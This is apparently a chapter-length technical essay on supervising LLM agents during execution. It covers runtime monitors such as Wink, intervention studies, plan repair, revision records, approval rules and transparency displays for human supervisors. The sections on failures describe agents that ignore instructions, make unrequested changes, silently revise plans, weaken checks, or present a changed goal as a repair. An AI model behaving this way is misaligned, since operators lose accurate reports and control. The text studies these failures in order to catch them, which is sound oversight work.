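Benchmarks consist of tasks that somebody selected. Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, report on a monitor that Meta put into its own coding assistant, which thousands of the company's developers use. They first read hundreds of sessions that developers had marked with a "dislike" and sorted the problems into types. They then had a language model look for these types in about 43,000 ordinary trajectories from five weeks of use:

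| Problem | Share of trajectories |
|---|---|
| The agent did not follow the user's instructions | 15.95% |
| The agent made changes nobody had requested | 6.62% |
| The agent kept making faulty tool calls | 14.02% |
| The agent got stuck in a loop | 5.21% |
| At least one of these | 29.2% |

Nanda and colleagues required at least 80% precision from the classifying model, so up to a fifth of these cases may be false positives. They don't report how many real cases it missed. The problems persisted when Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of trajectories with ignored instructions fell from 18.7% to 13.2%, but the share with loops rose from 2.2% to 3.6%, and the share with faulty tool calls stayed at about 11%.

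Wink uses a language model both to detect trouble and to write the correction, a combination that Liu and colleagues advise against. It inspects the trajectory at fixed intervals while the agent keeps working, then inserts any guidance into the agent's context after the agent's next action. Developers don't have to wait for the monitor, but it can't stop an action. Nanda and colleagues also noticed that the agent had sometimes recovered by itself before the guidance arrived. In the migration, an agent could start deleting the old table while Wink was still analysing the switch.

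Meta tested Wink for 15 days on live traffic, using half of it as a control group. The tool-call failure rate fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, tokens per session fell by 5.3%, and engineer interventions fell by 4.2%. Running time fell by 4.3%, but that difference could be due to chance. These effects are small, but they are more trustworthy than the paper's best-known figure because they come from a randomized comparison on real work.

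The reported recovery rate after a single intervention is 90.9% across 5,194 conversations. A language model scored each conversation by checking whether the agent stopped misbehaving and made progress in the 15 steps after the guidance. In a manual check of some tens of cases, 85.7% of the recoveries the model reported were real. If that share holds for the whole set, the agent recovered in about 78% of the conversations, plus any recoveries the model missed.

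This group is also affected by selection, because it includes only conversations where Wink intervened once, and an agent that kept misbehaving would usually have triggered it again. In the 5,360 conversations with several interventions, the rate was 79.1%. Neither figure shows how many agents would have recovered without help. A separate experiment comes closer to showing this. Wink found misbehaviour in 18.6% of its checks when it only watched and in 15.1% when it also gave guidance, a reduction of about a fifth.

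Nanda and colleagues examined a sample of the agents that didn't recover and found that 37% had ignored the guidance. Others had stopped too early, run into a broken tool or faced a merge conflict that was too hard for them.

Wink hides all its interventions from users, which keeps the conversation short. But a developer who follows the session sees the agent change direction without seeing the instruction that caused it, so Wink's corrections can themselves look like unexplained behaviour. If the guidance is wrong, the developer will blame the agent or rewrite the original request, and neither will help. The controller could avoid this by logging each alarm with the steps that triggered it and the full text of the guidance, even if the developer only sees a small marker in the session.

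### How many alarms are real

When the behaviour a monitor looks for is rare, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, of which 20 are bad, and a monitor catches 90% of the bad steps and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It raises 18 true alarms and 49 false ones (5% of 980), so only 27% of its alarms are real.

Improving the detection rate barely raises the share of alarms that are real. A monitor that caught all 20 bad steps would still raise 49 false alarms, so only 29% of its alarms would be real. Reducing the false alarm rate from 5% to 1%, with the original detection rate, leaves about 10 false alarms and raises the share to 64%. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the monitor, because the original monitor judges 94.9% of the steps correctly, while one that never raised an alarm would judge 98% correctly.

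False alarms also add up over a long run. If each good step has an independent 5% chance of triggering a false alarm, a run of 50 good steps has a 92% chance of at least one. LivePlan's results are similar. It consulted its adviser in 94% of the runs with DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini on SWE-bench Pro and in 83% of those with MiniMax. On SWE-bench Verified, 78% of the unaided runs contained at least one of LivePlan's ten signals, although about half of all runs fixed the bug. At least 28% of the runs must therefore have succeeded despite showing a signal.

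Whether 49 false alarms are too many depends on what each alarm triggers. If it triggers a query for missing customer numbers, 67 queries are little work for catching 18 bad steps. If it stops the migration or calls the database administrator, the same monitor is close to useless. Choosing which alarms should reach a person is a separate problem.

### Predicting a failure and preventing it

Intervening can make the outcome worse even when a monitor correctly predicts that an agent will fail. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict failure from a partial trajectory. On unseen tasks, it gave a failing run a higher risk score than a successful one about 94% of the time. When the predicted risk exceeded 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again or added a warning to the agent's context.

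On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, none of the three agents improved. GLM-4.7 at best stayed at 70%, Qwen-3-8B fell from 57% to between 50% and 55%, and MiniMax-M2.1 dropped from 64% to less than 39% in every version. Nearly all the damage came from interventions at the very beginning, when the agent would otherwise have succeeded at once. The agent then often abandoned a correct answer and began an unnecessary search, which triggered further interventions.

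Vasudev and colleagues explain the results with three rates. Let p be the share of tasks on which the agent fails without help, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by:

p × r − (1 − p) × d

Intervention raises the success rate only if the agent's failure rate, p, is greater than d / (r + d), where r is the share of failing runs that intervention rescues and d is the share of successful runs that it breaks. In a trial on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, with r at about 12% and d at about 56%. The threshold is 0.56 / 0.68, or 82%, so intervention should help slightly. The predicted gain, pr − (1 − p)d, is 4.5 points, and the trial found 4.7. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 points.

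The estimate of d comes from only a few successful runs. Like the losses in the LivePlan study, it also includes tasks whose outcome would have changed on any second attempt. The net change is still a fair measure of whether intervention helps, so the recommendation to try a monitor on 50 to 100 tasks before using it seems sound.

Vasudev and colleagues calculate that even perfect prediction would have added only 4 to 8 points to the success rate, because undoing a step rarely repaired a failing run. Letting the agent finish twice and picking the better result could have added 7 to 11 points. On HotPotQA with Qwen-3-8B, the agent succeeded 57% of the time with no intervention, 51% when the trained model decided when to intervene, and 49% when interventions were equally frequent but randomly timed.

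The mistake in acting on a risk score is that it describes only what happens if the agent continues. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, argue that the decision depends on a difference:

τ(h) = Q(intervene, h) − Q(continue, h)

h is the trajectory so far, and Q is the expected value of the outcome, including costs. Suppose two migrations each have an 80% risk of failure. In the first, the connection keeps dropping, but an administrator could finish the copy over another network. In the second, the agent has deleted both the old table and the backup, and no one can recover the 60 records. Calling the administrator is worthwhile only in the first case, while in the second the agent should stop before it does anything else.

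To measure this difference, Zhang and colleagues replayed ALFWorld runs up to a certain point and from there tried letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert program, and giving up. They then trained simple monitors on the results, using only the trajectory up to that point as input. Two of these monitors had the same inputs, model type and kind of decision rule, but one was trained to predict failure and the other to predict how well a handover would turn out. The failure monitor fell short of the best available choice by 0.51 on average and the handover monitor by 0.09, on a scale where success is worth about 1 and failure about −1.

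When the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was the best choice in 46% of cases and giving up was best in 48%, and the score didn't distinguish between them. Calibrating the score, or adjusting it so that a predicted 80% corresponds to failure in 80% of cases, doesn't help either. It usually rescales the scores but leaves the cases in the same order. In one test, calibration reduced a confidence score's calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but didn't improve the decisions.

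Zhang and colleagues then let the monitors make decisions during 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over when they asked for help. The agent with the failure predictor handed over 48% of its tasks and succeeded on 37%. The agent with a monitor trained on the results of all the options handed over 35% and succeeded on 45%, better than the 40% achieved by handing over every task. But these agents used small, older models that failed so often that giving up at the start of every task would have scored only 0.03 lower overall. The improvement was also small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its answer. The argument doesn't depend on these numbers, but the size of the benefit depends on having an intervention that works.

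### Replaying a run with one action changed

The fairest test of an intervention is to run the same situation with and without it. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, October 2026) does this in a simulated back office of an online shop, where agents pay compensation for late deliveries, process product recalls and correct the stock. The simulation can return exactly to any earlier moment. A supervising model follows a recorded run and sees every irreversible action, such as a refund or an e-mail, before it happens. It may replace one of these actions per run with another action, but it can't send the agent a message and isn't told whether the run will fail.

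After an intervention, the original agent continues from that point five times. It also continues five times with its own original action, and the score is the difference in success rates between the two sets. The control matters because restarting alone changes outcomes. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at a random step with the agent's original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without such a control, researchers would attribute those recoveries to the supervisor.

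Five models supervised the same 87 runs, 62 of which were heading for failure and 25 for success:

| Supervisor | Intervened on failing runs | Gain on failing runs | Intervened on successful runs | Change on successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 points | 2 of 25 | +0.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 points | 3 of 25 | +0.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 points | 1 of 25 | 0.0 points |
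| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 points | 8 of 25 | +0.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 points | 3 of 25 | 0.0 points |

No supervisor did net harm to the successful runs, where a change of 0.8 points is a single continuation out of 125. This looks much better than the losses on HotPotQA, but the five supervisors interfered with successful runs only 17 times between them. Canale and Soulis had also kept only successful runs in which the agent succeeded in at least four of five restarts, so these agents were unusually hard to disrupt. In the usual false alarm, the supervisor substituted a refund or an e-mail for the agent's own, and the agent still finished the task.

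The supervisors also look better here than they would if failures were rarer, because 71% of the runs were heading for failure. If only 20 of 1,000 runs were heading for failure, Gemini 3.8 Flash's rates would produce about 19 true alarms and 78 false ones. Its false-alarm rate is also a very rough estimate, since 2 false alarms in 25 runs is compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 26%.

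All five supervisors noticed nearly every failing run, so the differences in their gains come almost entirely from what they did and when. GPT-6.1 Sol shows this most clearly. In a second test, models read the complete record of a run, were told it had failed, and could replace one action at any step. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points in this test on the same 62 runs, close to the best of 13 models (Grok 4.7, with 51.3). It gained 14.5 points less as a live supervisor, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). The three other models that took both tests showed no clear difference, so the gap may be peculiar to this model. All the runs also come from one simulation, and a single agent produced 41 of the 62 failures.

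GPT-6.1 Sol tended to intervene early, and 81% of its live interventions on failing runs made the agent read a document or an order instead of correcting the pending action. For the other supervisors, the share was 41% to 48%. Reading leaves the later decision to the agent, which can make the same mistake again. A supervisor of the migration has the same choice when the agent is about to carry out S4 with 9,940 records. It can replace the switch with a search for missing customer numbers, which shows the agent the 60 gaps but doesn't make it act on them. It can instead substitute a command that copies the missing records, which will work only if the new database accepts them.

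## Revising the plan and recording the revision

A supervisor that replaces the agent's switch (S4) with a command to copy the 60 missing records has changed the plan, because none of the five steps includes that command. The change may well be right, but the people who approved the original steps are now relying on a list that no longer matches the run. The controller therefore needs a rule for choosing how to respond to an alarm, and it needs to record any change to the plan.

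### Responses to an alarm

Suppose that the search for missing customer numbers at the end of S2 finds 60. The possible responses are:

| Response | In the migration | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Go on to S3 | No later step needs what went wrong, for example a missing progress report |
| Retry | Empty the new table and run S2 again | The cause was temporary, and attempts remain |
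| Repair | Copy only the 60 missing records, then go on to S3 | The fault is small, and the rest of the plan still works |
| Replan | Make a new plan from the present state, such as exporting the old table to a file and loading it with another tool | The method itself doesn't work |
| Ask | Ask the data manager whether the new database should accept invalid postcodes | The agent lacks the knowledge or the authority to decide |
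| Stop | Leave both databases as they are | Going on could do damage, and nobody knows the cause yet |
| Undo | Empty the new table and let the application write to the old database again | The partial result does harm, and the agent can still reverse it |

The agent should not continue with 60 customers missing, because S3, S4 and S5 all need a complete copy. Retrying within the written limit follows the plan, but a repair or a new plan revises it.

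Stopping and undoing need preconditions, like any other step, because both can do harm. If the migration stops during the copy to wait for an answer, no new customer can sign up in the meantime, because the old database is read-only. Undoing becomes dangerous after S4, because switching the application back to the old database would lose every customer who has signed up since.

In *High-level Robot Programming and Program Execution*, Soutchanski argues that when much of a robot's program is still to run, repairing the plan and using the rest seems to take less computation than planning from scratch. His monitor can insert a few corrective actions, as the monitor for the tower of blocks did, or return to an earlier choice in the program and take another branch. Taking another branch helps when, for example, an action finished so late that the current branch will miss its deadline however fast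 the robot works.

### What a repair costs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that copying the 60 missing records takes 2 minutes and works 70% of the time, while a full copy takes 20 minutes and always works. An agent that tries the repair first spends 2 minutes in every case and another 20 minutes in the 30% of cases where the repair fails. The average is:

2 + 0.3 × 20 = 8 minutes

Going straight to the full copy takes 20 minutes. Trying the repair first saves time on average if its chance of working is greater than the time it takes divided by the time the full copy takes. Here that is 2 / 20, or 10%, so a repair that worked only 15% of the time would be worth trying.

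The assumption that the full copy always works is the weak point, because malformed records would make the copy fail too. The agent should read the error from the failed repair before spending another 20 minutes. If the error concerns postcodes, the agent should use the plan's alternative for rejected records.

Waiting for permission can also make a repair slower than a full copy. The plan permits a full copy after a lost connection but doesn't mention copying 60 records separately, so the data manager has to approve that repair. If approval takes more than 12 minutes, the full copy will be faster on average. A company can avoid this wait by approving certain kinds of repair before the run.

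### When to reconsider the plan

An agent can also reconsider its plan when no alarm has sounded. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) studied how often it should do so. The experiments used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent scores points by reaching holes that appear and disappear. A bold agent carries out its whole plan before it reconsiders, while a cautious agent reconsiders at every opportunity. Reconsidering takes time that the agent could spend moving.

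The bold agent did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious one spent time confirming plans that were still good. When the world changed rapidly, the cautious agent did better because it gave up on holes that had disappeared and noticed new ones nearby.

A rough calculation shows how the rate of change sets the interval. Suppose an agent reviews its plan every T minutes, each review takes c minutes, and something ruins the plan once every M minutes on average. After such an event, the agent works in vain for about T/2 minutes before the next review. The share of time it loses is then about:

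c/T + T/(2M)

This is smallest when T = √(2cM), provided that T is much shorter than M. If a review takes half a minute and the plan fails every 100 minutes, the agent should review it every 10 minutes. If the plan fails only every 10,000 minutes, the best interval is 100 minutes.

By this reasoning, the agent can be fairly bold during S2, since the old database is read-only and little can change. It should be more careful in the week before S5, when the application is writing to the new database all day. But the formula counts only lost time, and a mistaken deletion loses data, so the agent has to check S5's preconditions immediately before deleting anything, even if its last review was recent.

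The trade-off is also less severe when checks take little compute. A database query can look for missing customers every minute with almost no overhead, and the agent needs to consider a new plan only when a result affects a later step.

### How much of the plan to keep

An agent revising its plan can usually choose among several new plans that would work. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) argued in *Plan stability* that the agent should prefer one close to the original. They measure distance as the number of actions added plus the number removed. The table applies this measure to S3, S4 and S5, the steps that remain after the faulty copy.

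| New remaining steps | Added | Removed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the 60 missing records, S3, S4, S5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Empty the new table, copy all records, S3, S4, S5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| S4, S5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S4, S3, S5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The repair is closer to the original than the full copy is, as it should be. But leaving out the comparison in S3 scores as well as the repair, and postponing S3 until after the switch scores best. The measure also depends on how finely the plan is divided into steps. If emptying the table were part of the copy step, the full copy would also have a distance of 1.

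Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, corrected the earlier measure by taking the order of actions into account. They find the longest series of actions that appears in both plans in the same order, count the remaining actions in the two plans, and divide by the plans' combined length. The repair then scores 1/7 (0.14) and the full copy 2/8 (0.25). The plan that postpones S3 scores 2/6 (0.33), so it is now the furthest from the original. Leaving S3 out still scores only 1/5 (0.20), less than the full copy.

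Patrón and Birch combine this score with the difference between the two plans' expected final states. The combined measure doesn't reveal the missing check either if the planner assumes that every copy is complete. A revision with a small distance is therefore easier to read but not necessarily safe.

Fox and colleagues found that adapting the old plan kept more of it than replanning did and could also be faster. Their program could only handle changes that occurred before the first action. In *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning* (2020), Goldman, Kuter and Freedman extended the comparison to changes during execution. They used more than 700 planning and repair problems from three domains, and repair again took less computation and kept more of the old plan.

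Their program, SHOPFIXER, works on a plan in the form of a tree, in which large tasks branch into smaller ones. It repairs the plan in this order:

1. It follows the causal links from the fact that has changed to the first task that needed it.
2. If no remaining task needed that fact, it leaves the plan alone.
3. Otherwise it returns to the larger task that contains the affected one and plans again from there.
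4. It keeps the actions that the agent has already carried out, since no planner can undo the past by editing a list.

Goldman and colleagues consider plan stability particularly important when people are involved, because a radical change after a trivial disruption confuses them. Stability also saves a supervisor work, because checks and approvals for unchanged steps can often remain valid.

### Revising travel itineraries

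Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, compared repair with replanning on a task that companies already give to language-model agents. Each case starts with an itinerary that the traveller has accepted. Then a flight, hotel or attraction becomes unavailable, and the system has to produce a valid itinerary under the original requirements. The researchers tested three methods:

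- **Full replanning:** a language model extracts the requirements, and a constraint solver called Z3 builds a complete itinerary without looking at the old one.
- **Hierarchical repair:** a planner called IPyHOPPER, which uses no language model, rebuilds the smallest affected branch of the old plan and moves up to a larger branch if that fails.
- **Local editing:** a language model adds, replaces or deletes individual items in the old itinerary.

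The experiments covered 500 cases with a single disruption and 200 with two or three at once. The methods that use a language model were run with Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Flash, so the table gives ranges for those methods. An edit is a change to one booking or one day's activity.

| Method | Success, one disruption | Edits | Success, two or three | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
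| Full replanning | 85–97% | 6.6 | 84–93% | 9.0–9.1 |
| Hierarchical repair | 97% | 1.0 | 89% | 2.2 |
| Local editing | 67–89% | 1.0 | 67–76% | 2.1–2.2 |

After one disruption, full replanning kept about 65% of the accepted itinerary, while the other methods kept about 92%. On the 346 trips that both hierarchical repair and replanning with Gemini revised successfully, replanning averaged 6.8 edits and hierarchical repair averaged 1.0, so the gap isn't due to replanning succeeding on harder cases. With replanning, a traveller who lost one flight would have had to read and approve almost seven changes on average.

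The solver had no instruction to stay close to the old itinerary, though, so its large changes are hardly surprising. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* therefore shows what replanning does without a stability requirement, but a planner can be given one. *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* presents the first method that aims to guarantee the smallest possible distance from the old plan.

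Replanning's advantage appeared when several parts of a trip failed at once. On 50 trips that lost a flight, a hotel and an attraction together, replanning with Gemini succeeded on 46, hierarchical repair on 41 and local editing with Gemini on 19. Hierarchical repair usually finished in about two seconds but reached its five-minute limit on 12 of the 200 trips. Local editing made few changes but used 32 to 42 times as many tokens as replanning, depending on the model. The methods also differed in their budgets and feedback, so Yuan and colleagues don't attribute the results to the size of the revision alone.

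A sensible rule for the migration would be to try a repair with a short time limit and, if that fails, to replan while keeping every step that still works.

### Revising a running program

Many agents write a short program that makes a series of tool calls, so revising the plan means rewriting code that is partway through its run. *ControlScope* (Ning, Li et al., 2026) tested how much of that code a reviewing model should be allowed to change. The reviewer saw the task, the program and the results so far. In the first condition, it could only let the program continue. In the second, it could also change the arguments of the next tool call, such as a file path. In the third, it could also replace all the unfinished code. In every condition, the agent could still plan its next program when the current one ended.

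A DeepSeek Flash model wrote all the programs and reviews, and the reviewer ran either in fast mode or with extended reasoning. The table shows the number of tasks completed. AppWorld is a simulated collection of everyday apps.

| Tasks | Continue | Change arguments | Replace code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 file tasks, reasoning reviewer, three runs | 13 | 13–14 | 15–16 |
| 20 file tasks, fast reviewer, four runs | 13 | 11–13 | 10–13 |
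| 87 household tasks in ALFWorld | 85 | 86 | 87 |
| 134 other household tasks in ALFWorld | 134 | 134 | 127 |
| 585 tasks in AppWorld | 414 | 413 | 416 |

More freedom to revise therefore gave no reliable gain. The largest gain was two or three extra tasks out of 20, from the same small set each time. In AppWorld, replacing code also renewed the allowance of app requests, which gave that condition an advantage. In ALFWorld, the reviewer that could replace code was also free to leave it alone, yet it lost seven tasks that the unrevised programs completed.

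Replacing the code worked better than changing the next call's arguments for one program and worse for another. In the first case, the agent had to select students from 75 records, and its program read them one at a time until it reached the limit of 100 tool calls. Changing the next call's arguments didn't fix this, but a reviewer that could replace the code switched to reading records in batches and finished in 18 calls. In the second case, the next call accepted a list of files, so a reviewer limited to changing arguments extended the list from 2 files to 75 and finished in 11 calls. The reviewer that could replace the code overlooked this option and needed 25 calls.

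Revising can also prevent an agent from finishing. On a task that involved sorting files into folders, the agent replaced its program 35 times in one run and used all 100 calls. When Ning and colleagues replayed the run with the first replacement but no later reviews, the agent completed the task in 77 calls. In two other failed runs, 49 of 71 replacements and 46 of 62 would have reached the goal if the reviewer had not intervened.

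Later revisions sometimes complete a repair that the first one only began, so holding an agent to its first revision can reduce its success rate. Among 23 runs that had replaced code, keeping only the first replacement reduced the successes from 14 to 11 and turned no failure into a success. A milder rule, which protected each replacement for five calls, cut the model's output by 19% but completed 13 of 20 tasks instead of 14.

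Frequent review also takes much more computation. On the 87 ALFWorld tasks, the reasoning reviewer that could replace code led to two more successes than no review, with about 30 times the output. On the file tasks, a single fast review halfway through led to 13 successes with 20 reviews in total, while continuous review led to 14 successes with 294 reviews. These results resemble those from the slowly changing Tileworld, where a cautious agent gains little from its reviews.

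### The revision record

A revision record is a log entry of what changed in the plan, what triggered the change, what evidence supported it and who authorized it. *Plan Maintenance for Continuous Execution Management* (McCormick, Belov and colleagues, 2010) describes a military precedent, PLEXUS, which Lockheed Martin built to maintain plans for US air operations with more than 300 interdependent missions. PLEXUS inserts repairs into running plans, keeps a history of plan versions, and notifies the monitors of the parts that changed. Only the planner may change the plan's structure, while the monitors report the progress of each action.

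For the migration, suppose the copying tool's log shows that the connection dropped during the last 60 records. The record for the repair could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Plan version | 2, replacing version 1 |
| Trigger | The search after S2 found 60 missing customer numbers |
| Evidence | Query result 17, with the 60 numbers; copying tool log 9, with the lost connection |
| Steps added | S2a: copy the records with those 60 numbers, without changing any field |
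| Steps removed | None |
| Constraints carried over | The goal is still all 10,000 customers; the old database stays read-only; S3 must pass before S4; all preconditions of S5 remain |
| Authority | Standing rule approved by the data manager before the run: the agent may add reversible copying steps that use only S2's tools |
| New failure handling | One attempt at S2a; after another lost connection, empty the table and run the full copy; if the database rejects any record, write it to a file and ask the data manager |

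The controller should write as much of the revision record as possible. It can compare the two stored versions of the plan to find the added and removed steps, and the monitor can supply the trigger. As in the rest of the log, the evidence consists of identifiers for raw results. The agent only has to propose the new step and give its reason. The controller should refuse to run S2a until the record exists, because a record written after S2a runs can't be used to stop it.

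The constraints need their own field because a new plan can lose them without anyone deciding to drop them. A replanner that receives only the goal and the present state has no information that the old database must stay read-only. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) describes a planner that stored the rationale for a plan along with its steps and used it to find problems and possible fixes. A replanner can use the purpose field in the migration plan the same way. If that field explains why S3 exists, the replanner is less likely to treat S3 as a redundant count.

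New steps also need failure handling. Without the last entry, the plan would cover a failure of S2 but not of S2a, and the agent might improvise another revision.

### Failures the record should expose

In a silent revision, the agent changes what it does while the declared plan stays the same. The agent that skipped S3 because of the tool's success message logged a reason but left the plan at version 1. The controller can detect a silent revision by matching every action to a step in the current version and checking for skipped steps. Instructions from a monitor can cause the same problem, as Wink's hidden guidance did, so the record should include them too.

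Endless replanning shows up as a series of new versions with no progress between them. Ning and colleagues' run with 35 replacements would have produced 35 records. Three revisions in a row without a newly confirmed effect, such as a fall in the number of missing customers, are a better sign of trouble than the total number of revisions, since some of their agents succeeded only after several. The controller can then ask a person instead of freezing the plan, because Ning and colleagues' rules for protecting a revision rescued no runs.

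A revision can weaken a safety step without removing it. For example, S3 might keep its name but now check only that the copying tool reported success. This is harder to notice than a record that lists S3 as removed, so the controller has to compare every field of every step, including the expected effects and permitted tools. It should also confirm that whatever a new step relies on exists, because a new plan can be stated confidently and still be wrong about the facts, like the one that led SAGE's agent to look for a nonexistent file.

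The most serious failure is presenting a change of goal as a change of plan. If the agent can't copy the 60 malformed records, it might revise S2 to "copy all valid records" and S3 to "confirm that all valid records arrived". The new plan would look like a careful repair, and every check would pass with 9,940 rows, but the company asked for 10,000 customers. Copying the original goal word for word into the revised plan makes this conflict visible.

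Yuan and colleagues' benchmark tests for a related failure. In 125 of the single-disruption cases, the traveller had lost a required hotel and no valid itinerary remained, so the right answer was to report the conflict. Hierarchical repair did this in every case, full replanning with DeepSeek V4 Flash in 68%, and local editing with Qwen 3.8 Flash in 48%. The remaining cases include errors and invalid outputs as well as itineraries produced despite the conflict, so we can't tell from them how often a model relaxed the requirements. The results still show that an operator can't rely on an agent to report that its task has become impossible.

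### Which revisions need approval

The size of a revision is a poor guide to whether someone should approve it. Changing one argument of the copying tool from "halt on error" to "skip" can lose 60 customers, while replacing the whole copying program with a faster one may be harmless. A person should approve a revision in advance if it does any of the following:

- changes the goal, an expected effect or a condition for stopping
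- removes, weakens or postpones a check
- gives the agent a tool, permission or data that the step did not have
- adds an action that is hard to undo, or brings one forward
- raises a retry limit or a budget

By these rules, the agent may copy the 60 missing records under its standing permission. It needs the data manager's approval to blank out the 60 postcodes, because the expected effect was an unchanged copy. Moving S3 to after S4 also needs approval, although the distance between the two plans is zero. If the disk fills up, the agent must ask the database administrator before deleting the old table early.

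The agent doesn't need approval to retry within the limit, add checks, or make reversible repairs that use only a step's existing tools. It should always be free to stop, as long as it alerts someone who can deal with the read-only database. If the controller can't determine which kind of change a revision makes, it should request approval. This will happen often with a prose plan, because software can't reliably determine whether a reworded sentence has weakened a check.

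## Informing the human supervisor

A data manager approving a plan revision can only judge what is on the screen. A message such as "S2 failed, approve new plan?" leaves out the evidence, and the full log is too long to read while the run waits. The controller therefore has to choose what to show, when to interrupt, and which decisions to leave to the manager.

### Three levels of information

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) divides the information a supervisor may need into three levels. It adapts these levels from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive the elements of a situation, understand what they mean together and predict what will happen next.

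Suppose the new database has rejected 60 customer records because their postcodes are invalid. The three levels could then contain the following:

- **Level 1, what the agent is doing and intends to do:** S2 has copied 9,940 of 10,000 records. The agent has paused, and proposes to switch off the new database's postcode check and copy the other 60 records unchanged.
- **Level 2, why:** S4 needs all 10,000 customers, another attempt at S2 would fail for the same reason, and the agent may not alter customer data.
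- **Level 3, what it expects and how sure it is:** The copy should take two minutes. Nobody has tested whether the application can handle an invalid postcode.

The levels don't build on each other. Chen and colleagues suggest that the proposed action and its likely outcome may be enough in an emergency, without the reasons. In the migration, the last sentence of level 3 is probably the most useful, because the manager learns from it what to test before approving.

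The aim of transparency is calibrated trust, which means accepting the agent's decisions when they are right and overriding them when they are wrong. Chen and colleagues stress that they don't expect trust to rise with transparency. A supervisor who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. A display that leads the supervisor to accept every proposal has failed, even if the supervisor likes it.

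### An experiment that varied the levels

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues with a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of the robot on a separate display. Everyone used four versions of the display, in varying order:

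1. The robot's surroundings, resources and current goal (level 1)
2. The same, plus the main reason for its current action (levels 1 and 2)
3. The same, plus its predictions, such as its arrival time and resource use (all three levels)
4. The same, plus how uncertain its information was

With the third display, participants understood the robot's reasoning better than with the second and predicted its future state better than with either of the first two. They also trusted it more. The displays made no difference to participants' workload or how well they knew the robot's current state. Adding uncertainty brought no further benefit, and trust fell slightly, though not significantly.

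These effects were moderate. η², which runs from 0 (the display made no difference) to 1 (it explained all the variation), was about 0.06 for understanding and 0.10 for trust. The reported results don't show whether participants trusted the robot at the right moments. Higher average trust helps or does harm depending on whether the robot is usually right.

Other experiments looked at decisions as well as awareness. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that operators consistently performed better across the group's studies as the agents became more transparent. The 2018 review describes two experiments with different results for workload. Mercado and colleagues found that performance and trust rose with each level of transparency without extra workload. Helldin and colleagues found that information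 about a sensor's accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets correctly, but it also increased their decision time and workload. The extra time is acceptable before S5, which can wait a day, but it would be a problem for someone supervising fifty agents.

### Explaining why the agent needs to replan

Supervisors also ask questions that a fixed display doesn't anticipate. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, listed several that a planner should be able to answer:

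- Why did you do that?
- Why didn't you do something else?
- Why is your proposal cheaper, safer or more efficient than mine?
- Why can't you do that?
- Why do I need to replan at this point?
- Why do I not need to replan at this point?

To answer the question about replanning, the agent has to name the condition that has failed and the later step that needs it. It should also explain why a smaller response won't work and what will happen if the plan stays the same. For the rejected records, a good answer would be:

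> S4 needs every customer in the new database, and 60 are missing (query result 17). The database rejected them because of invalid postcodes, so repeating S2 will not help. The new plan adds two steps before S3 and leaves S3, S4 and S5 unchanged. We need to decide before S4, because going back will be harder once new customers sign up after the switch. If you reject the change, the migration stops here. All 10,000 records are still in the old database, but nobody can sign up while it is read-only.

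By contrast, "I revised the plan to make sure that all records transfer successfully" contains nothing the manager could check. An agent could say the same about almost any revision, including a harmful one.

When a supervisor asks why the agent changed its plan, the controller can take most of a good answer from the query result, the plan's "needed by" field and the revision record, without relying on the language model. It can use the same records to explain why the agent kept its plan after something went wrong, since the agent doesn't need a new plan if no later step depends on what went wrong. A reason for replanning drawn from these records holds whether or not it is why the model proposed the change.

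*PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that shows replanning by agents that operate ordinary applications through the screen. The user sees the current and proposed plans side by side, with a summary of the differences. The system keeps completed steps as a fixed record and changes only the remaining ones. It also displays a branching history of plan versions, each labelled with its cause, such as a user's instruction or a stalled step.

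PLOVER can also start a revision itself. It treats an agent as stuck only if the agent is repeating its actions and successive screenshots hardly differ. Either sign alone could be harmless, since repeated clicks may be a sensible retry and a still screen may mean a page is loading. When PLOVER finds that an agent is stuck, it marks the step as failed and proposes a recovery step with a short reason.

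PLOVER lets users take over the mouse and keyboard, but it does not yet add their actions to the plan. If a manager copied the 60 records by hand, the plan on the screen would be out of date, and PLOVER might propose copying them again.

### Deciding when to interrupt

A supervisor who isn't watching the screen depends on alerts. Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2003), in *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, sorted alerts into eight categories because each usually needs its own monitoring method and response. The examples from the migration are invented.

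| Category | Example from the migration |
|---|---|
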